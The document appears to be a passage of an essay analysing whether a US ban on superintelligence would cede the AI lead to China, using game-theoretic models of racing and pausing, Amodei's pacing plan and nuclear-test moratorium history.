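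A country that has fallen behind can also steal the leader's work. AI security specialists rate developers on a five-level scale, and only a developer at the top level could withstand a determined attack by a major state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally put the leading AI companies at level two or three. Even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. A thief would need enough chips and skilled staff to run a stolen model, and the United States has both. But the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act forbids possessing a superintelligence, so Congress would probably have to amend it before the country could use a stolen one. Governments might also try to sabotage a rival's project, which raises separate problems about enforcement and war.

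An intelligence explosion is the best answer to most of these points. If AI improved itself fast enough, China could go from a small lead to an enormous one before anybody copied its work or built a defense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the same speed would make China more likely to lose control, because its developers would have almost no time to check each new system before the next one replaced it. The reply is sound, but it only shows that losing control would be more likely. Control might still turn out to be easy, or Chinese researchers might work out how to keep it before the explosion began. Even so, the strong version of the ceding argument needs AI that improves too fast for any rival to respond and yet stays under its owner's control throughout, and its proponents should explain how the Chinese government could keep up with that speed if no other government could.

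Each of these obstacles would limit an American lead too. A supporter of a ban who says nuclear weapons and slow deployment would protect the United States from a Chinese superintelligence must accept that they would also protect China from an American one. Americans would therefore give up less by halting. Someone who says superintelligence would let America secure the free world permanently can't dismiss the danger of China having it.

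### Whether authoritarian control would be worse

Most people who argue that a ban would cede the AI lead to China think China would put a decisive advantage to worse use than the United States would. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei saying "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and calling China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. He describes its government as an autocracy that runs a high-tech surveillance state. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) counts AI-enforced global totalitarianism among the main dangers and wants export controls on hardware and legal limits on surveillance to prevent it.

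Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. With obedient AI in their place, a dictator would have much less to fear from his subordinates. If his country also had a decisive advantage, no foreign power could remove him either. His regime might then rule the world for a very long time, which is why some people consider this outcome nearly as bad as human extinction.

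Katzke and Futerman agree that extreme concentrations of power, such as Xi Jinping's, are dangerous, but they think an American superintelligence would create the same danger at home. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, including Congress and the courts, and could carry out a coup far more easily than anyone can now. A race would make this worse because the project would have to be fast and secret, leaving little room for public oversight. They suspect that no constitution could restrain so much power, in which case the best Americans could hope for would be an enlightened despot.

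Some of the people building AI share part of this worry. The other major risk Altman names, according to Kumari, is one person or company having too much power. Axios reports that Amodei lists AI companies among the dangers and admits this is awkward for the head of one. The Decoder points to a smaller version of the problem that already exists. Anthropic supplies its model Claude to classified government networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to track down migrants. The outlet suggests that Amodei could help strengthen autocracy at home while trying to protect democracy from foreign autocrats.

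These replies show that an American victory could end in dictatorship, but not that it would be as likely to do so as a Chinese victory. The United States would start with elections, independent courts and a press that can expose abuses, while China would start with one party in control of all three. That difference matters a good deal if American institutions have time to act, but much less if a few people gain control of a superintelligence before Congress knows it exists.

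How much better American control would be than Chinese control depends partly on what Congress does beforehand. Congress could require that no official or executive be able to command a superintelligence alone, that outsiders can inspect its instructions for hidden loyalties, and that courts can review its use against Americans. These rules would not reassure people in other countries, who would have no vote on how the United States used a decisive advantage. For Americans, though, they would considerably strengthen the moral case for leading. An opponent of a ban who relies on that case but also opposes binding rules on AI companies is asking the public to trust whoever is in charge.

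## Working out the choice with numbers

If two countries feared a catastrophe enough, both would be better off stopping than racing, so an agreement between them could hold. Stopping alone is much harder to justify when the rival is certain to race, and the case for it depends largely on whether it would make a catastrophe less likely.

Both conclusions come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They bear on the last premise of the ceding argument, which compares a one-sided ban with a continuing race. A model can show which beliefs about the danger of superintelligence would make a ban sensible, though no model can show how dangerous superintelligence is. Someone who disagrees with the result can look for the number she disputes.

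### Two dilemmas

People who call the AI race inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. The table below illustrates one with made-up numbers. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China stops, the United States gets 4 by racing and only 3 by stopping. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 1, though each could have had 3 if both had stopped. A treaty wouldn't help unless someone enforced it, because each country would gain by cheating.

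Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the country that did it might lose control of what it built.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Each country does best to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Both outcomes are stable, meaning neither country gains by changing its choice alone, but both countries prefer the one in which they stop. To reach it, each needs to be confident that the other will stop too.

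Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In both tables, a country does worst if it stops while its rival races, so the idea doesn't justify stopping first, though supporters of a ban sometimes cite it as if it did.

The second table also shows how much trust an agreement needs. If q is the chance that China stops, stopping is worth 3q to the United States and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so stopping is better when q is above one half. Katzke and Futerman's example makes mutual restraint worth 10 and keeps the other payoffs the same, so stopping is better when q is above one ninth. (Their table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in the cells where one country races.) They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain a treaty. That follows if mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as a mutual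 race, which they assume.

### What turns one dilemma into the other

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, works out when each dilemma applies. In its model, two countries choose between a normal pace of development and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The first to build human-level AI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c from accidents, misuse and war. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

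Suppose finishing first is worth A, finishing second is worth B, and a country that keeps to the normal pace against an accelerating rival has a chance x of finishing first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of finishing first from one half to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the expected loss from accelerating, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent, the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20. Restraint is then stable if c is 21 but not if it is 19.

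Restraint in the RAND model means continuing AI development at a normal pace, so its results have little bearing on a ban. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares building superintelligence with not building it. Racing alone stops being attractive once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10 percent makes a mutual halt stable. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. A commenter replied that winning might be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, at least for a leader who expected superintelligence to save him from aging and death. The risk would then have to exceed 50 percent.

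The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, even though much of the American debate is about that. But the worse losing would be, the more trust a halt requires. Suppose winning is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −20, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If losing is worth −1, the post's formulas imply that the United States should stop once it is 28 percent confident that China will too. If losing is worth −10, it needs to be 68 percent confident. Someone who shares Bessent's view of a Chinese victory therefore has good reason to demand strict verification, but no reason to think that an agreement could never hold.

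### Why a worse catastrophe may not stop a race

In both the RAND model and the LessWrong model, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too, however terrible the catastrophe would be. The rival's effort already exposes everyone to the danger, so the country can't reduce that danger by stopping, but it can improve its chance of winning by racing.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) describes a cancellation effect. When each country assumes the other will race, it counts the harm from a catastrophe equally whether it races or holds back, so only the prize for winning affects its choice. Tan finds that a more harmful catastrophe even widens the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which countries deploy a system although the danger outweighs its expected value. He also expects that smaller disasters won't deter any country as long as the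 winner still takes everything.

Tan contrasts his result with RAND's, in which a large enough danger makes restraint stable. The two results are more compatible than he suggests, because RAND describes countries that can still choose restraint together, while Tan describes countries already racing. The disagreement is about whether China will race regardless of what the United States does or might change course in response.

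Tan suggests making developers liable for the harm they cause, or requiring the winner to share the prize. He accepts that nobody could collect damages after an existential disaster. It is also hard to see who would impose liability on the Chinese or American government. Sharing the prize looks more useful between states, because a country that expects a share of the benefits has less to fear from coming second.

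*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In equilibrium, the two countries sabotage each other, and the possibility of "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Root finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

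### The Leuven model

Roussel and colleagues offer the model closest to the question of a ban. They build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team's score is its capability minus its precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its precautions determine the chance of disaster.

Suppose that cutting corners can matter as much as skill, and that two teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is one-half if neither team knows how capable anyone is, and two-thirds if both teams know how capable everyone is. When no team has this knowledge, the chance rises to 80 percent with five equally hostile teams, and falls to zero with two teams that are half as hostile.

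The result about knowledge is weaker evidence against inspections than it seems, because it concerns how close the competitors are, while an inspector would be checking whether a country was racing at all. The larger limitation is that every team in this model is trying to build the AI, and none can decide to stop. In the model, a team that sees a rival's victory as total defeat also can't rate disaster as any worse.

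Roussel and colleagues give two countries a choice between racing and pausing, and let a catastrophe cost more than defeat. Their model uses five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, measures how far the leader is ahead. It is 0 when the countries are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W.
- C is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win. At C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Both countries pay it, whoever caused it.
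- Uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can overcome a lead.
- Safety, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader finishes first with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the other country pauses multiplies a country's odds of finishing first by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

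Let Q be the rival's chance of finishing first when both make the same choice. A country does better to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))Q/(1 − s) − 1.

It does better to pause even though its rival is racing when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)Q/(1 − s) − 1.

Q is smaller for the leader than for the follower, so the two formulas produce four thresholds. Depending on where C falls among them, Roussel and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

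- In Preemption, both countries race.
- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, as in a trust dilemma.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.

### A worked example

If W = 1, so that the winner gains everything, and σ = 0.2, the boost B is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, which roughly doubles a country's odds of winning when it races against a pausing rival. The thresholds then simplify to 3.52Q − 1 for joining a pause and 6.33Q − 1 for pausing alone.

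| | Either country, no gap | Leader, gap of 0.2 | Follower, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of finishing first (Q) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Pauses if the rival pauses | C above 0.76 | At any C | C above 1.57 |
| Pauses even if the rival races | C above 2.16 | C above 0.70 | C above 3.63 |

When the countries are level, they race if C is below 0.76 and both pause if it is above 2.16. Between those values, they face a trust dilemma. A mutual pause can therefore be stable even if a catastrophe would be somewhat less bad than a safe win would be good. The claim that racing is best whatever the other side does is true only when C is below 0.76.

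A lead changes the result. The leader is likely to win anyway, so it has little reason to run a 15 percent risk. The follower will probably lose if both play safe, so it has more to gain from cutting corners. These are the payoffs with a gap of 0.2, the leader's first:

| | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | 0.50, 0.31 | 0.43, 0.24 |
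| Leader races, follower pauses | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.47, −0.11 |
| Both race | 0.47, 0.08 | 0.32, −0.07 |

At C = 1, the ceding argument is right about China's behavior. When the United States pauses, China raises its payoff from 0.27 to 0.31 by racing, because the increase in its chance of finishing first, from 27 to 44 percent, outweighs the added risk. The United States is still right to pause, since it gets 0.50 by pausing and would get 0.47 by racing.

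If Chinese leaders think losing control would be about twice as bad as winning would be good (C = 2), China would get 0.24 by racing past a pausing leader and 0.27 by pausing too. It would then pause out of self-interest, contrary to the prediction, even if its leaders didn't care about humanity as a whole.

A longer American lead makes China harder to persuade to join a pause. China's threshold for joining is 0.76 when the countries are level and 1.57 when the gap, Δ, is 0.2, and it approaches 2.52 when the gap is enormous. Some people in Washington want to lengthen the lead before slowing down. That would make an American pause safer for the United States, but on these numbers it would also make China less willing to join. The gap has no units, and nobody has shown how to convert a lead of seven months into a value of Δ.

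### When stopping means a ban

In the Leuven model, a country that pauses can still win. Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt to maximize safety. In the example, a leader that pauses while the follower races still finishes first 56 percent of the time, and when it does, its superintelligence is safe. That is the main reason pausing unilaterally can be worthwhile. A country that bans superintelligence gives up this chance for as long as the ban is in force.

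Under a permanent ban, the United States would have no chance of finishing first if it stopped. With everything else unchanged, if China races, the United States gets −0.15C by stopping and 0.73 × 0.85 − 0.15C, or 0.62 − 0.15C, by racing. Racing is better by 0.62 whatever the value of C, because 0.15C is subtracted in both cases and cancels out. This is Tan's cancellation effect, and it means the model no longer supports stopping alone.

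But this assumes that the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent whether China races alone or against the United States. It might well be lower without a competitor, since Chinese developers would have less reason to skip tests. If the risk fell to 10 percent, a permanent unilateral ban would be the better choice once C passed about 12. At C = 99, a ratio that the LessWrong post considers plausible, a fall of less than one percentage point would be enough to favor the ban.

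A unilateral ban could also raise the risk. If Chinese developers took less care than American ones, leaving superintelligence to them might raise the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 20 percent. Racing would then be better at every value of C, and a larger C would strengthen the case for it. So two people who both think a catastrophe would be immeasurably bad can reach opposite conclusions about a unilateral ban if they disagree about whether it would raise or lower the risk. Too little is publicly known about Chinese safety practice to settle that disagreement, and supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act most need to defend their estimate of how the risk would change.

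*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes one way waiting could lower the risk. It models two companies that care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of that research, so when the leader waits, the danger stops growing until the follower catches up.

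They find that both companies race when the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, racing is stable, and so is keeping pace with safety research. When the risk is high, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. In one of their intermediate cases, a leader that slows down this way earns 0.340 for each unit of its current profit, compared with 0.345 from racing at once, so it races. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

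This supports a short pause by a country with a lead more than it supports a permanent ban. In the high-risk case, the leader gains from slowing down briefly and then resumes racing. A country that adopts a permanent ban gives up its lead and gets only the benefit of the delay and any effect the ban has on China's later behavior.

### How much the assumptions matter

The thresholds in the Leuven model depend heavily on the values chosen for W and σ. If W is 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, evenly matched countries join a pause above 0.23 and pause alone above 1.22. If σ is 0.1 and W is still 1, those thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.86. No one can measure W or σ well enough to choose between these results. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it, so the model leaves out the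 chance that both countries would race at great expense and fail.

The 15 percent risk is their own estimate, drawn from surveys of researchers. In the model, it also sets the speed boost a country gets from racing, so changing the risk changes both. If the boost stays at 0.75 and the risk falls to 5 percent, level countries join a pause only when C is above 4.28 and pause alone only when it is above 9.61. If the risk is 30 percent, they join a pause at any C and pause alone when C is above 0.30. In each case, a mutual pause is still stable when a catastrophe is bad enough. The 0.76 figure depends on these assumptions, so a legislator should not cite it as a measurement.

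Countries in the model choose only once, but real governments can watch each other and change course. The RAND report extends the model to many rounds, and human-level AI might arrive in any of them. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when human-level AI is probably far off and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to race permanently if the other cheats, but that threat is weak if superintelligence is a few months away, because too little time would remain for the punishment to matter.

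The threat also works only if cheating is detected. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a company can hide a new system, the larger the lead it can build, so at intermediate levels of risk, companies stop holding back if detection takes long enough. Openness about systems that companies use only internally would help in that case, but not when the risk is low, because the companies would then race anyway.

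The game may also need more than two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third capable country would make a pause harder to sustain, and Armstrong and colleagues found that more competitors usually mean more danger. Each government also contains people with different interests, and a president facing an election may value a visible lead now more than a safer decade later.

The choice between racing and pausing leaves out a third option, continuing under stricter safety rules. Roussel and colleagues guess that this would be best only in a narrow range of cases, but they haven't modeled it, so their paper can't show that a ban is better than regulation.

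Anyone can check the algebra, so the authors' ties to the Future of Life Institute are no reason to doubt it, but they are a reason to look closely at claims that algebra can't settle, such as the claim that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. The evidence for that claim is mostly Western, including an open letter and a poll from the institute itself, American opinion surveys, the British safety summit of 2023, and an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. In the worked example, though, the leader pauses at fairly low values of C, and the outcome then depends on how the follower sees the danger.

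### When Washington and Beijing disagree about the danger

Both countries in the Leuven model put the same value on C. Roussel and colleagues list this among its limits, and Abraham and colleagues say the same of their own assumption that both sides see the risks alike. Real governments are unlikely to agree so neatly. The thresholds still work if each country applies its own value, provided that each knows the other's. With W = 1, σ = 0.2 and an American lead of 0.2, the outcomes are as follows:

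| | Beijing puts C at 1 | Beijing puts C at 2 | Beijing puts C at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington puts C at 0.5 | Both race | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| Washington puts C at 1 | Washington pauses, Beijing races | Both pause | Both pause |

If Beijing puts C at 1, it races in either row. If the American government became more worried, it would switch from racing to pausing, while China kept racing. Opponents of a ban describe this situation, and it doesn't require China to be reckless. Beijing could think a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good and still race, because it is behind.

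If Beijing puts C at 2, a pause becomes possible even if Washington is fairly unworried. Someone who wants both countries to stop may therefore achieve more by persuading Chinese officials of the danger than by persuading Americans who already accept it.

The governments could also agree about the cost and disagree about the risk. If Beijing believed that its own developers had only a 5 percent chance of losing control, and expected the same boost from racing, it would join an American pause only if C were above about 6.7. Chinese leaders could accept the warnings about human extinction and still race if they thought that only other countries' developers would lose control.

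Each government also has to guess what the other believes. Suppose Washington puts C at 0.5 and Beijing puts it at 2, but Washington thinks Beijing's figure is 1. Washington then expects Beijing to race whatever happens, so Washington races too, and Beijing does better to race than to pause. Washington gets 0.55 and Beijing gets −0.07, whereas a mutual pause would have given them 0.73 and 0.27. They miss that pause because Washington is wrong about what Beijing believes.

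## Who should commit first

Washington could test its guess about how much Beijing fears a catastrophe by stopping work on superintelligence first and watching what Beijing does. If Beijing carried on, the United States would lose part of its lead. The size of that loss would depend mainly on whether the US commitment took effect only once China also stopped, and whether it expired automatically.

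### Four designs

The boldest design is to stop at once, with no end date, and invite others to follow. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes this approach. It sends the strongest signal that a country is sincere, because a government that secretly meant to win would be unlikely to stop this way. But it also gives Beijing what it would most want from a negotiation, an American halt, before talks begin. Chinese leaders might still stop because they fear what their own companies would build, but they would no longer need to stop to get the United States to do so. The design fails if China carries on and Congress is too slow or too divided to repeal the law.

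A halt can instead have a fixed term. Congress might stop frontier development for three months, announce what Chinese response would extend the halt, and let companies resume automatically if none came. Legislators could then limit in advance how much of the American lead is lost. A fixed term sends a weaker signal, because a country seven months ahead can lose three and still lead, and Beijing may suspect American companies of using the time to prepare their next training runs. A rival that knows the end date can also wait for it instead of responding. The halt might also outlast its purpose if supporters repeatedly see signs that China is about to respond and win extensions.

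Under a reciprocal commitment, Congress would pass the prohibition now, but it would take effect only when named rivals had stopped developing superintelligence. The United States would give up none of its lead by making this promise, and Beijing would know exactly what it would get in return for halting. But Beijing would have less reason to believe a promise that requires no sacrifice up front. If both countries promise to stop only after the other has stopped, neither ever will, so the law would have to set a date for both to stop. Someone would also have to judge whether China had complied. A president could block the ban by refusing to certify a genuine halt, or trigger it by accepting a Chinese decree that nobody enforces.

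Washington could also negotiate before legislating. American companies would keep working while diplomats settled the limits and inspections, which Congress would then write into law. This protects the American lead and produces the clearest obligations, but offering to talk shows very little commitment. Superintelligence could also be built before the talks end, and either side could use them to stall.

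### Going first or setting conditions

Representative Casar argued at a conference in Washington in September that leading in diplomacy doesn't require the United States to wait for an international agreement, and that guardrails at home are "the best way to show we are serious" (Common Dreams, 2026). He added that American safeguards would also slow dangerous AI abroad, because Chinese models benefit from American technology.

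Casar is right that Beijing has little reason to believe an American government that asks for restraint and shows none. But "guardrails" covers rules that would reduce the American lead by very different amounts. Compulsory safety tests would shorten it by days, but Beijing would learn little about American intentions from them, because a government that intended to win would also want its products tested. A halt would be much stronger evidence of restraint, but it could eliminate the whole lead. To make Casar's argument work, the United States would have to find a measure that is almost as convincing as a halt but shortens the lead by little more than testing would.

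One possible first step is for American developers to delay releasing finished models. In an example from ChinaTalk, Chinese developers gain about six months of progress by following American ones, so holding each American model back for an extra six months would set both back by about the same amount. Shorter delays have some precedent. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Nobody presented either delay as an offer, so Beijing had no reason to take it as one. Delaying a release also doesn't limit training, so it is weak evidence of willingness to accept a ban.

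Senator Sanders wants the law and a treaty together, and told the same conference that "none of this can just happen in the United States alone". Common Dreams reports that he has also called on Trump to negotiate a pause and a ban on superintelligence with Xi, citing the missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987. That treaty is a poor precedent for stopping first, because NATO decided in 1979 to station new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate, began deploying them in 1983, and removed them only under the treaty. It better supports negotiating from a position of strength, which is closer to what Sanders's critics want.

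Supporters of conditional commitments argue that a country shouldn't have to bet its security on a rival's goodwill. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she thinks could work without trust. Even Bauschard, who finds the usual arguments about a race with China poor, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

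Supporters of conditions disagree about how much pressure to apply. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so he wants Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" and to give it up in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that safety talks should be kept apart from the economic contest and should aim for less than a package deal. The goal would be for each side to see what the other fears and how the other is responding.

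Such a threat would give Beijing a reason to accept, which an invitation alone does not. But a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain Chinese technology, and a threat would seem to confirm that warning. The threat would be easier to defend if Washington attached it to limits that also bound American companies.

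### One-sided promises by companies

AI companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They don't yet ask anyone to slow down, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, their reasoning is that no company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same fear among the companies' heads.

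The letter therefore belongs with the proposals to negotiate first, and signing it did not set the employees' companies back in the race. Its request is still useful under any of the four designs, because nobody can rely on a reciprocal halt until there is a way to check it, and developing one does not reduce the lead.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whether or not other developers did the same. The policy allowed the company to loosen this commitment in an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, but not because of ordinary competition. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

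Anthropic could see that it would lose customers and influence if it paused while its competitors carried on, and it had no way to make them stop. A state is in a better position because it can bind all its companies at once and restrict exports to rivals. A law also takes longer to change than a company policy, which makes it more believable than Anthropic's pledge but harder to abandon if the rival doesn't respond.

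In June, Anthropic said the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. By that summer, neither company was offering to stop on its own.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei tries to get around this by making the first step small. He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment,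 but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

By pacing he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. He says explicitly that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone.
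2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

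The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei considers a global pause unlikely.

He treats China both as a country to negotiate with and as the reason democracies can't slow down very far. His rule lets them slow only by the size of their lead, so he pairs pacing with tighter controls to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and give them more room to slow down. He backs restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorized distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

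The plan depends heavily on those controls. If the lead is about seven months, using all of it to slow down would still fall short of the year or two that Amodei wants. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic claimed that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That would be just enough, but the lead doesn't exist yet, and the company has an interest in rules that protect its models from copying. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would gain time without sacrificing the American lead. That can be true only if China slows down as well, or if the controls lengthen the lead as fast as the slowdown uses it up.

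The New Indian Express objects that the essay asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Using the Leuven model, it argues that a follower stops trying to overtake when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that taking away its chips doesn't have this effect. It counts three paragraphs in the essay on chips and one sentence on exchanging incident data with Beijing. The objection fairly criticizes the plan's chances of winning Chinese cooperation, but it is weaker against Amodei's other aim, which is to make an American slowdown safe if China never cooperates.

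The same article doubts that anyone could enforce the "speed limit" on self-improvement that Amodei proposes. He cites SALT, the American and Soviet missile talks, as a precedent. Satellites could count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference only if a government lets them in.

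In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. International coordination with China is a separate step. Amodei, like Casar, is therefore prepared to see Congress act first, but they differ on how much of the lead Congress should risk.

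Amodei also describes how one company's restraint can spread without an agreement. When Anthropic hires someone who chose it because of a particular safety practice, he asks the new employee to tell the companies they turned down. After a few messages, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to have this influence, and that its racing encourages others to race too. No similar market would let American restraint put pressure on the Chinese government.

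### Osgood's theory of graduated steps

*An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), by the American psychologist Charles Osgood, proposes a way for a country to go first without risking everything. Osgood called it GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". The country announces a small concession that its rival can verify, explains that it is part of a series, and carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything. It invites the rival to reciprocate but lets it choose how, since some concessions may be easier for the rival than others. The country continues for several rounds even if the first gets no response, and makes larger concessions if the rival reciprocates. If the rival takes advantage, the country resists that particular move without abandoning the series.

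Osgood reasoned that hostile governments interpret a single concession as a trick or a sign of weakness, but that a long series of announced and completed steps is harder to dismiss. He also required that no step weaken the country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Americans could risk being wrong about Soviet intentions because a Soviet attack would still have been suicidal.

AI has no exact counterpart to that ability. The closest is being able to resume development and still be ahead, which depends on the lead, the chips and the research teams. A three-week halt would leave this ability mostly intact, but a permanent halt would eventually destroy it. Osgood's theory therefore doesn't support the Act's ban, even though it is a theory of going first.

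Anthropic's acceptance of outside evaluators fits Osgood's method fairly well, because it is public, checkable and only a small sacrifice, and the company didn't wait for anyone else to go first. The rest of Amodei's plan fits badly, because it would pair the concession with new chip restrictions on China. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The writer cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats, but admits that the study didn't test political leaders.

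China could answer a small American step with an equally small one. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to a Concordia AI report cited by The Korea Times. Getting the other five to publish results too would require very little of Beijing, and anyone could check whether they had.

### When states went first

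Governments tried almost all of these designs on nuclear testing. In March 1958 the Soviet Union stopped its tests and invited others to follow. It had just finished a large series, so it gave up little by stopping. The United States and Britain went ahead with their own tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from October 31, while the three countries negotiated a treaty, if the Soviet Union also refrained. Moscow resumed testing at the end of September but stopped again in early November, and the halt then lasted nearly three years without inspections. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961, carrying out more than 50 tests in little over two months. It had prepared for them while the talks went on. The next March, President Kennedy told Americans that he had learned never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium".

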